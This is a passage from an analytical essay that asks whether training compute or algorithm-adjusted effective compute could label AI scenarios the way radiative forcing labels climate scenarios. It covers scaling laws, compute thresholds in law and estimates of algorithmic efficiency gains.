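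The High-to-Low and Medium scenarios show the advantage. Their estimated warming in 2100 is 2.8 °C and 2.9 °C, so a label based on that figure would barely distinguish them. But in 2100 the Medium world still emits 34 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while the High-to-Low world has reached net zero. Van Vuuren and colleagues extended both scenarios to 2500 using simple assumptions. Warming eventually settles at around 4 °C in Medium, but returns to about 1.5 °C by 2300 in High-to-Low, after people spend two centuries removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide.

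The names also describe something governments can influence directly. A finance ministry can plan for falling emissions more easily than for a forcing of 4.5 watts per square metre.

Without forcing levels to define them, the new scenarios are harder to compare with older ones. "High" has no unit, and its meaning depends on the rest of the set. Emissions in 2100 are 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in the new High scenario, compared with about 126 billion in SSP5-8.5, the top scenario of the previous set. The designers of that set tried to keep forcing comparable with older scenarios, which helped researchers separate the effect of new scenarios from the effect of new climate models. Van Vuuren and colleagues chose not to do this again because they think CMIP's standard test experiments are better for comparing models. To compare the scenarios themselves, researchers have to run the old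 and new emissions through the same model, as Hausfather did.

Emissions still predict warming well. In Hausfather's figures, each additional 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted between 2024 and 2100 goes with roughly half a degree of extra warming, and all seven scenarios closely fit this relationship. These are central estimates from one simple model, and the scenarios also differ in other gases. Even so, total carbon dioxide, measured in tonnes, could label the scenarios almost as well as forcing does.

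The framework still uses forcing. Researchers may combine one of the new climate simulations with a different society only if that society would produce a similar path of global forcing. Van Vuuren and colleagues call this the premise of the approach. They say the limited research so far supports it and ask for more.

### Warming levels as an alternative

Another option is to organise results by temperature. A global warming level is an amount of average warming, such as 2 °C, at which researchers compare simulations regardless of scenario or year. They usually use the period when a simulation's 20-year average warming passes that level, much as Byers and colleagues did for their map of hotspots. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC used warming levels alongside scenarios and cumulative carbon dioxide emissions to connect findings from different fields.

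Warming levels avoid much of the uncertainty about how sensitive the climate is. A more sensitive model reaches 2 °C earlier than a less sensitive one, but researchers can use both to study a 2 °C world. Old simulations also stay useful. Meinshausen and colleagues note that researchers can use the 3 °C period from a run with implausibly high emissions to study a world with lower emissions and a more sensitive climate.

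But a warming level doesn't specify a date. By Hausfather's estimates, the world reaches 3 °C in the 2080s under High and around 2110 under Medium. A coastal city would have about 25 years longer to prepare under Medium, probably with a different population and income. A warming level also doesn't correspond to any particular climate policy. Sanderson and colleagues point out that adaptation planners who receive results by warming level have no simple way to look up the range of hazards a given policy might lead to.

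Some effects also depend on more than the current temperature. Sea level at 2 °C depends on how long the world has been warm. Ocean acidity depends on the carbon dioxide concentration, which can differ between two models at 2 °C.

Climate modellers can start a simulation from emissions but not from a warming level, because the simulation calculates temperature. They can still sort the finished runs by warming level, including those that start from emissions. An impact researcher can therefore use the periods at 2 °C of warming from several of the new scenarios, and a government can use the full range of outcomes from one of them.

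## Could training compute play the same part for AI?

Training compute resembles radiative forcing more closely than any other candidate metric for AI scenarios. Both are physical quantities with a single unit, and both come partway along a chain of causes. Money buys the chips and electricity that supply compute, which is used to train a model on data and give it certain abilities. A scenario matrix could have rows for the size of the largest training runs by 2030, such as 10<sup>27</sup>, 10<sup>28</sup> or 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, and columns for storylines about society.

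### Why compute is attractive

The compute behind a model depends on how many chips the developer used, how fast they are and how long they ran. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. One A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. Because large runs are so expensive, developers plan them in detail and know before training starts roughly how much compute a model will take. Nobody can know its test results that early. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also confirm the total without seeing the model or its data.

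Compute is also easy to convert into a dollar cost. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP costs about $7 million and a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Researchers could therefore estimate compute from an economic storyline, much as they estimate emissions from an SSP.

Governments could limit compute, too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how countries might check that none is secretly conducting a large training run. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre, install cameras to detect any chips being removed, and check logs of what the chips had done. A country would pass if its unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, which makes them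 easier to track. Most of the more technical methods still need years of development, but a scenario writer could already add a compute limit to a storyline the way climate modellers add a carbon price to an SSP.

### Scaling laws

The scientific case for compute rests on scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the size of a training run and the resulting model's loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss is low if the model gave a high probability to each token that actually came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

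*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The fitted values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28.

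A second formula gives the compute:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

For each token, the model uses about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Its training compute was about 6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>), or 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The first formula gives a loss of 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. The table compares Chinchilla with three hypothetical models.

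| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, with more data | 7 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.96 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.94 |
| Larger, with less data | 700 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.04 |
| Larger, with more data | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.81 |

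The first three models are like the coal society and the cattle society. They differ a great deal, but they use the same compute and end up with fairly similar losses. The total compute nearly determines the loss if developers divide it sensibly between parameters and data.

### Predicting loss and predicting abilities

But few people care about loss for its own sake. In the table, a hundred times more compute lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.81, so the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 16% instead of 14%. Neither figure shows whether the model can fix a software bug or help someone plan a cyberattack.

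Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these links is perfect. On a few tasks, models with lower loss did worse, although performance on some of these tasks recovered in still larger models. On other tasks, scores jump suddenly, sometimes because nearly right answers get no credit. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concludes that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale.

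Scaling laws are a good counterpart to the link between forcing and global temperature. But AI researchers have no method as reliable as pattern scaling for predicting particular abilities from loss.

### How fast compute grows, and how far it could go

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. The largest training run it knows of took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. A larger run since then may have gone unreported, because leading developers now publish little about their training runs.

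When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from the chips used, the money spent or the model's benchmark results, according to Our World in Data's notes on the same data. Estimates based on benchmark results cannot help to show that compute predicts capability, because they assume it does.

Electricity supply is one limit on the growth of training compute. In an older report, Epoch AI estimated that the data centre sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts then under discussion for 2030 could support training runs of 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. If runs kept growing fivefold a year from the size of Grok 4, they would pass the upper figure around mid-2029. Growth may slow before then. Epoch AI also found that about a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs, and that runs may not keep getting longer beyond 2027.

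Money also limits how fast computing power can grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled. OpenAI and Anthropic had perhaps 15–20% of the working stock at the end of that year, so for now they can outgrow the industry by taking a larger share. If they started at 20% and grew a third faster than the world, they would use about 80% within five years. For them to keep quadrupling their computing power each year after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. According to the analysis, this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

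### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers already use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train counts as a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangers and report serious incidents. Third Way notes that the Commission can also apply these rules to a model below the threshold because of its capabilities.

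A 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted their own rules on safety plans and incident reports for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, uses 10<sup>26</sup> operations but applies most of its requirements only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's definition at first also included a minimum training cost of $100 million, but the state replaced that definition with California's in March 2026, the Center for Data Innovation reports.

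These thresholds may not last. California's technology department must report each year on whether the scope of SB 53 should change, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that has no compute threshold and covers companies by how much they spend. In Congress, a bipartisan draft from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

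### A better model from a smaller run

Two OpenAI models released six months apart provide the clearest evidence against compute as a common metric. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Earlier generations had each used around 100 times as much as the one before. Yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into one score per model, and GPT-5 scored 2.65 against 2.09 for GPT-4.5. Frontier models were gaining about 0.55 points a year, so GPT-5's lead was equal to about a year of progress.

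The reason is how OpenAI divided its compute between pre-training and post-training. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then shapes what the model does with its knowledge. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Then they found effective ways to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These methods rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training reinforces whatever led to good answers.

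Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training tenfold without losing performance. For example, a developer that used to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. The first model would cost about nine times as much to train, and so use roughly nine times as much compute, but the two models would perform equally well.

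Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 both scored 2.51 in the comparison by Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates that o3 used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, or at most about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so Grok 4 used at least eight times as much as o3. The compute figures are estimates, and models with the same score can still differ. Even so, an eightfold difference is very large compared with radiative forcing, where a watt per square metre from most causes has nearly the same effect.

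A defender of compute could reply that this was a one-time change. Post-training was easy to expand because it had been such a small part of the total, and according to one estimate it was growing tenfold every four months. Epoch AI argued that this could not last much more than a year, after which developers would need larger runs again, and expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5. Better models would then go with more compute again, but a given amount of compute would still produce a better model than it used to, because every later model can use the new methods too. A scenario from 2023 that described what a model of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could do would still be out of date.

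### Compute that training totals miss

A reasoning model also uses much more inference compute. To produce one token, a model needs about two operations per parameter, so one with 70 billion parameters needs 7 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP for an answer of 500 tokens. If it first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it needs about 100 times as much and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. Its training compute is the same in both cases. Because the same model can score differently depending on how long it reasons, Ho and colleagues list several models with their reasoning settings.

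Adding inference compute to training compute would not solve the problem because, unlike watts from methane and watts from carbon dioxide, the two can't be converted at a fixed rate. An operation during training can improve every answer the model ever gives, while an operation during inference improves only one.

FLOP is also a poor measure of what chips can do at inference. A chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so its speed depends on memory and connections to other chips as well as arithmetic. In November 2026, Epoch AI built an index that includes these factors. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, by this measure the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

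Distillation raises a different accounting problem. A developer can train a small model on a large model's outputs, which gives it some of the large model's ability for much less compute. If the small model's total excludes the compute used to train the large one, a capable model is grouped with weak ones. If the total includes it, adding up the totals for ten small models distilled from the same large model counts that compute ten times. New York's lawmakers originally covered distilled models explicitly, but removed that provision when they adopted California's definition.

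### Which compute should count?

A scenario could measure the compute used in the largest single training run, all the compute one developer has, or the world's stock of chips. Analysts often express the last two as an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Quantity | Recent estimate | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (Grok 4) | About fivefold a year since 2020 |
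| Chips available to one developer | 1.7 million H100 equivalents (OpenAI, end of 2025) | About fourfold a year |
| AI chips operating worldwide | 16 million H100 equivalents (end of 2025) | About threefold a year |

Most laws use the largest training run, but this can mislead about who is ahead. xAI trained the largest known model, yet it had the fewest chips of the five developers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with about a third of OpenAI's total. The final run is also a small part of the work. Epoch AI reported that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

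A developer's total compute explains GPT-5 better. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. By this measure, the better model again used more compute. But the total also includes chips that serve customers, about half of OpenAI's in 2025, and outsiders can only estimate how a company divides the rest.

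The world's stock of chips is the easiest of the three to estimate from sales, and it limits how much work AI can do, but it is a much poorer guide to the best model. At full speed, 16 million H100s could perform about 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations a year, enough for a thousand training runs the size of Grok 4's, but nobody uses them all for such runs. The five best-equipped developers probably had less than half of the stock, and much of the rest was used for things like choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

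The best choice therefore depends on the outcome being studied. A developer's research compute suits a scenario about the first dangerous capabilities, and the world's stock of compute suits one about jobs or electricity. A scenario writer could convert between them by assuming what share of the stock the leading developer holds. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* does this. It projects that the world's stock will grow 2.25 times a year and the leader's share 1.5 times a year, so the leader's compute will grow about 3.4 times a year. But that share depends on competition, investment and government policy, which belong in the storyline, so the conversion mixes the storyline axis with the compute axis.

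### A first filter or a measure of risk?

Hooker criticises the use of compute thresholds in law, calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. No law includes a reason for setting the line at 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> operations rather than elsewhere, and vague rules for counting operations give developers an incentive to stay just below it. She also points to small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, for example, easily beats Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters.

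That example is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares parameter counts rather than compute. Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the 6*ND* formula, Falcon used about five times as much training compute, not 22 times. Falcon still performed worse, which supports Hooker's point, but the compute gap is much closer to what a year or two of better methods might explain.

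Heim and Koessler accept much of this and themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, but they argue that Hooker misses what thresholds are for. A threshold should only be a first filter, which selects models for closer study and spares other developers the paperwork. Tests should then be used to decide which precautions a selected model needs. European law similarly requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although smaller platforms can also do harm. Better indicators of risk exist, but regulators can't measure most of them before a model is finished.

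Later developments have supported each side on different points. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning, the main kind of post-training at the time, usually added only about 1% to it. Reasoning training has since made that advice out of date, and California's law also counts later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Heim and Koessler also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, but within about a year a smaller training run had produced a better model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still treats inference compute, distillation and low-compute fine-tuning as serious weaknesses of thresholds, much as Hooker did.

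A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. When Hooker wrote, no model in use exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 81 above that level by the end of 2028, and 165 above the European threshold. Hooker proposed moving the threshold each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models. This would keep the number manageable, but it would make a poor label for a scenario. The meaning of "the top 5% of models in 2030" depends on the other models in the set, just as the meaning of the "High" climate scenario depends on the other scenarios.

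How well a compute threshold works as a filter depends largely on whether regulators want to study dangerous abilities early or stop them from spreading. Epoch AI estimates that models that run on a personal computer trail the frontier by less than a year. A dangerous ability will therefore probably appear first in a very large model, where a threshold gives regulators a chance to study it, but the threshold will do little to stop the ability from spreading through small models a year later. Heim and Koessler mainly want regulators to be able to study such abilities early, and for that purpose they have the better argument.

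Training compute could be a good legal filter for AI models, as Heim and Koessler argue, without being a good substitute for radiative forcing. A compute threshold works as a filter if most of the models that first pose new dangers are above it, even if many harmless models are too. But compute can define the rows of a scenario matrix only if worlds with the same compute have similar AI.

### How compute does on the five tests

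Compute only partly passes the first test, which is whether different causes can be added up in one unit. Operations on different chips in different countries can be added together, but compute is only one cause of better models. Hooker cites studies in which developers removed duplicate and poor-quality text from the training data and got the same performance from less compute. Radiative forcing covers every important cause of warming in watts, but that improvement in the data can't be expressed in FLOP.

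Training compute mostly passes the second test, because quite different societies could reach the same level. Competing companies or a government might train a model with 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that an American state project with the same share of the economy as the Apollo programme at its peak, about $244 billion a year for three years, could carry out a training run of 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. A society without access to the best chips would struggle to reach that level, so some cells in the top rows would be empty, as they are in the climate matrix.

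Compute comes close to passing the third test for loss, but fails it for capabilities. The source of the uncertainty matters as well as its size. Scientists are unsure how much 4.5 watts per square metre of forcing will warm the planet, but for reasons unrelated to society. What 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP produces depends on how developers divide it between pre-training, reasoning and experiments, and those choices depend on competition and regulation, so a modeller needs to know about the society as well as the compute to estimate capabilities.

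The fourth test requires weak or slow feedback, and compute clearly fails it. Warming takes decades to affect emissions, but revenue from one generation of models helps pay for the chips that train the next. At the highest levels, scenario writers can't set compute first and then work out its effects. If compute can keep quadrupling only in an economy that AI has already transformed, a writer who picks one of the top rows has already assumed much of the outcome.

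Training compute only partly passes the fifth test. The unit, an operation, will be the same in 2030, apart from differences in numerical precision. But algorithms keep improving, so 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP will produce a much more capable model then than it did in 2025.

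## Does adjusting compute for better algorithms solve the problem?

Effective compute corrects for improvements in algorithms by counting better methods as if they were extra compute:

*E* = *A* × *C*

Here *C* is training compute and *A* is the gain in efficiency since a reference date. Suppose developers in 2026 need a tenth of the compute they needed in 2023 to reach the same performance. With 2023 as the reference, *A* is 10, and a 2026 training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP has an effective compute of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

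Like radiative forcing, effective compute has the advantage of putting different causes into one unit. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better training data as well as better algorithms, so *A* includes the cleaned-up data that raw FLOP missed. The causes multiply, so their logarithms add. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and compute accounts for about 60% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Effective compute can also account for GPT-5, which took less compute than GPT-4.5 but used it more efficiently.

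### How researchers estimate *A*

Nobody can observe *A* directly, so researchers infer it from models' results. One method is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. But few models perform at the same level, so one unusual pair can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold gain every month would multiply efficiency by 5<sup>12</sup>, or more than 200 million, in a year.

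The other method is to fit a scaling law that also includes the date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, using more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 that measured how well models predicted two standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). Halving every eight months is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency a year.

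Compute and methods improved together over those years, so their effects are hard to separate. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, attributes 60–95% of the improvement to more compute and data and 5–40% to better algorithms. The statistical model also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI concedes that this was false and cites the researcher Parker Whitfill, who says the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

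*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers' own technologies make the compute needed to reach a given capability vary by a factor of up to 61, while improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5. A scenario with one *A* for the whole industry therefore assumes something about how quickly those technologies spread.

Later estimates of the yearly gain have mostly been higher. In their work on combining benchmarks, Ho and colleagues estimated efficiency from their capability scores and three families of Meta's Llama models. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), MIRI, an American institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, looked only at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

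| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training, frontier models | About 6× (4× to 20×, depending on the Llama family) |
| MIRI (2025) | Catching up with existing capabilities, 2023–2025, including post-training | 16× to 60× |
| Epoch AI (2026) | A best guess for all training | About 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) |

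Some of the spread comes from measuring different things. Catching up can be quicker than advancing the frontier because a developer can learn from a model that already exists. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model distilled from Google's BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute, but training it that way required BERT to exist first.

Even so, the differences are far too large for a scenario label. After three years, *A* is 27 if the yearly gain is threefold and 1,000 if it is tenfold. Two teams could agree on the FLOP in a future training run and still place it in rows of the matrix that differ by a factor of 37.

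### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to explain the roughly 22,000-fold gain that the eight-month halving time implied for 2012 to 2023.

They started with ablations, removing or replacing one component of a model to see how much more compute it then needed. The model was a small Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. Replacing its newer method of encoding word order with the original one raised the compute needed by 44%. Changing how the model rescales the numbers passing through it changed the compute needed by up to 87%, while changing the schedule for adjusting its parameters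 changed it by less than 5%.

The gains also did not fully compound. Multiplying the separate effects of the changes and of the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer gives a compute saving of a factor of 21.7, but the measured saving was a factor of 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a component may do worse in a system designed for a different component.

The researchers also searched the literature for improvements they had not tested. A mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2, better datasets by a factor of 3, and better ways of dividing text into tokens by a factor of 1.6. Multiplied by the 7.9 from their own tests, these give a factor of about 76. The 22,000-fold estimate is nearly 300 times larger than this total from small-scale results.

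Next they trained LSTMs of many sizes, up to about 20 million parameters, and Transformers up to about 29 million. They subtracted the loss that no model can avoid and fitted a line to each design on logarithmic axes. The remaining loss fell in proportion to *C*<sup>−0.067</sup> for the LSTM and *C*<sup>−0.093</sup> for the modern Transformer, where *C* is compute. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower, better level.

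Gundlach and colleagues then extended these lines to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| Moving from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 |
| Dividing compute better between parameters and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 |
| **Total** | **About 3,360** |

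The second row is the gain from adopting Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between model size and data, which replaced an earlier rule that favoured larger models. That gain also depends on scale. Together, the first two rows account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. An earlier version of the paper, which Gundlach and colleagues presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, put the total at 6,930.

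The apparent speed of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design, so nothing new is invented between runs. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs still rises by about 63% a year, because each larger run widens the gap, while their efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2.

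The finding that the two designs scale differently is better supported than the size of the gain. The lines fit the experiments closely, and an earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs. But the experiments were small enough to finish in three days on eight older chips, and Epoch AI describes an earlier version of the paper as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". In the paper's checks, changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% gave totals from 485 to 35,860, even with the loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP held fixed. More careful tuning of the LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. The exact total is therefore of little use to a scenario writer, but using a single *A* is a problem as long as the slopes differ.

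### Why there is no single multiplier

A simplified example shows the problem. Let *C* be compute in units of a reference run, and suppose that the old and new algorithms follow

*L*<sub>old</sub> = *C*<sup>−0.05</sup> and *L*<sub>new</sub> = *C*<sup>−0.06</sup>

To match a new-algorithm run of size *C*, the old algorithm needs a larger run of size *A* × *C*. Setting the losses equal gives

(*A* × *C*)<sup>−0.05</sup> = *C*<sup>−0.06</sup>

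and therefore *A* × *C* = *C*<sup>1.2</sup>, or *A* = *C*<sup>0.2</sup>.

| Size of the run with the new algorithm | Multiplier *A* | Run with the old algorithm that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10<sup>5</sup> | 10 | 10<sup>6</sup> |
| 10<sup>10</sup> | 100 | 10<sup>12</sup> |

A team that tested the new algorithm only at the reference size would conclude that it was worthless. A team that tested it at 10<sup>5</sup> would set *A* to 10 and give a run of 10<sup>10</sup> an effective compute of 10<sup>11</sup>. An old-algorithm run of 10<sup>11</sup> would have the same effective compute, but its loss would be 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the new-algorithm run. The old-algorithm run would have to be ten times larger to match that loss.

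The adjustment can still work if the multiplier varies. An extra part per million of carbon dioxide adds less forcing when the air already contains more, and climate scientists handle this with a formula. AI researchers could likewise replace the constant *A* with a function of compute. Effective compute would then mean the compute that the old algorithm would have needed to reach the same performance, which is well defined as long as the old algorithm could reach it. But nobody will train an LSTM with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to measure this directly, so the only way to place a new frontier model on the scale would be to measure its performance and extrapolate the old algorithm's line to the same level. That would make effective compute a capability score expressed in FLOP, which could not be used to predict capability because it would be calculated from it.

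Economists face the same difficulty when they forecast AI progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain in an appendix that researchers usually treat capability as *A* × *C* and calculate *A* as whatever compute leaves unexplained. They consider the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues conclusive against this model. As an extreme alternative, they suggest one in which, with *K* for capability,

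*K* = min(*A*, *C*) × *C*

In this model, better algorithms stop raising capability once *A* reaches *C*, until developers also have more compute. For example, one world has *A* = 1,000 and *C* = 100, and another has *A* = 100 and *C* = 1,000. Both have an effective compute of 100,000, but the first has a capability of only 100 × 100 = 10,000, while the second has 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. If this model is right, algorithms and compute are much less interchangeable than carbon dioxide and methane are in the climate matrix.

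This affects what a scenario should assume about a limit on training runs. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, discusses a proposed international limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The proposal's designers also wanted to restrict research into algorithms, partly because they expected the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold a year. Forethought argues that such a limit may work better than the designers assumed. Using figures from an earlier version of the LSTM study, it compares a 21,400-fold gain as training runs grew with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP.

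Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more compute each year. Under a lasting limit on compute, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs. If so, *A* depends on a society's policies as well as its compute, and data from a period of rapid growth cannot show what *A* would be under a limit.

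### Could a constant be good enough?

A scenario for the 2030s could use a recent Transformer as its reference instead of an LSTM, and the same experiments suggest that a constant *A* would then work much better. Gundlach and colleagues also trained Transformers without the improvements made since 2017, and these had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093. By the same algebra as before, a thousandfold increase in compute changes the multiplier between those two designs by a factor of only about 1.4, compared with about 15 between the LSTM and the modern Transformer. A thousandfold increase is more than the gap in training compute between Grok 4 and the largest training run that Epoch AI thought the electricity supply could support in 2030.

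Results from a public competition support the same conclusion. Since 2024, programmers have competed to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) combined the results with earlier data and estimated an efficiency gain of about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. The gains were similar in models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger in the smaller models, and none of the changes clearly depended on scale. However, the competition fixes the size of the model, so entrants look for methods that work at that size and would probably miss an invention that only helps in much larger runs.

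Wider comparisons also offer support. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) calls scaling laws "surprisingly portable" across architectures and numerical precisions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that efficiency has grown at a similar rate whether measured from training compute or from the price of running models, once the effect of cheaper hardware is removed. Despite their appendix, Cunningham and colleagues assume in their main calculations that capability depends on the product of *A* and *C*, which they acknowledge holds only if gains do not depend on scale. They also note that capability scores have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude, which suggests that a tenfold increase in compute raises scores by about the same amount at any scale.

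The opposing evidence comes mostly from newer methods. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs grew with compute. One found a 7-fold advantage at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and the other a 20-fold advantage at 10<sup>20</sup>, so they disagree about its size, but both contradict the constant factor of 2. Reasoning training may also depend on scale, because reinforcement learning rewards correct solutions and a small model may never produce one. Nobody has yet measured this as cleanly as the change from LSTMs to Transformers. Filtering training data may instead help small runs more than large ones.

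The choice of test also changes *A*. Andrej Karpathy trained a model that matched the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, on a test of common-sense sentence completion, using less than a third as much training text. But his text came from a collection of educational web pages. Gundlach suspects that it suited that test especially well, so a different test might have shown a smaller gain.

Treating *A* as constant across scales is therefore a reasonable approximation over a few years with no major change in design, and the uncertainty about *A*'s growth rate is a bigger problem than its dependence on scale. The approximation fails when researchers find something as important as the Transformer, and long-range scenarios have to allow for that possibility.

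### Effective compute in safety frameworks

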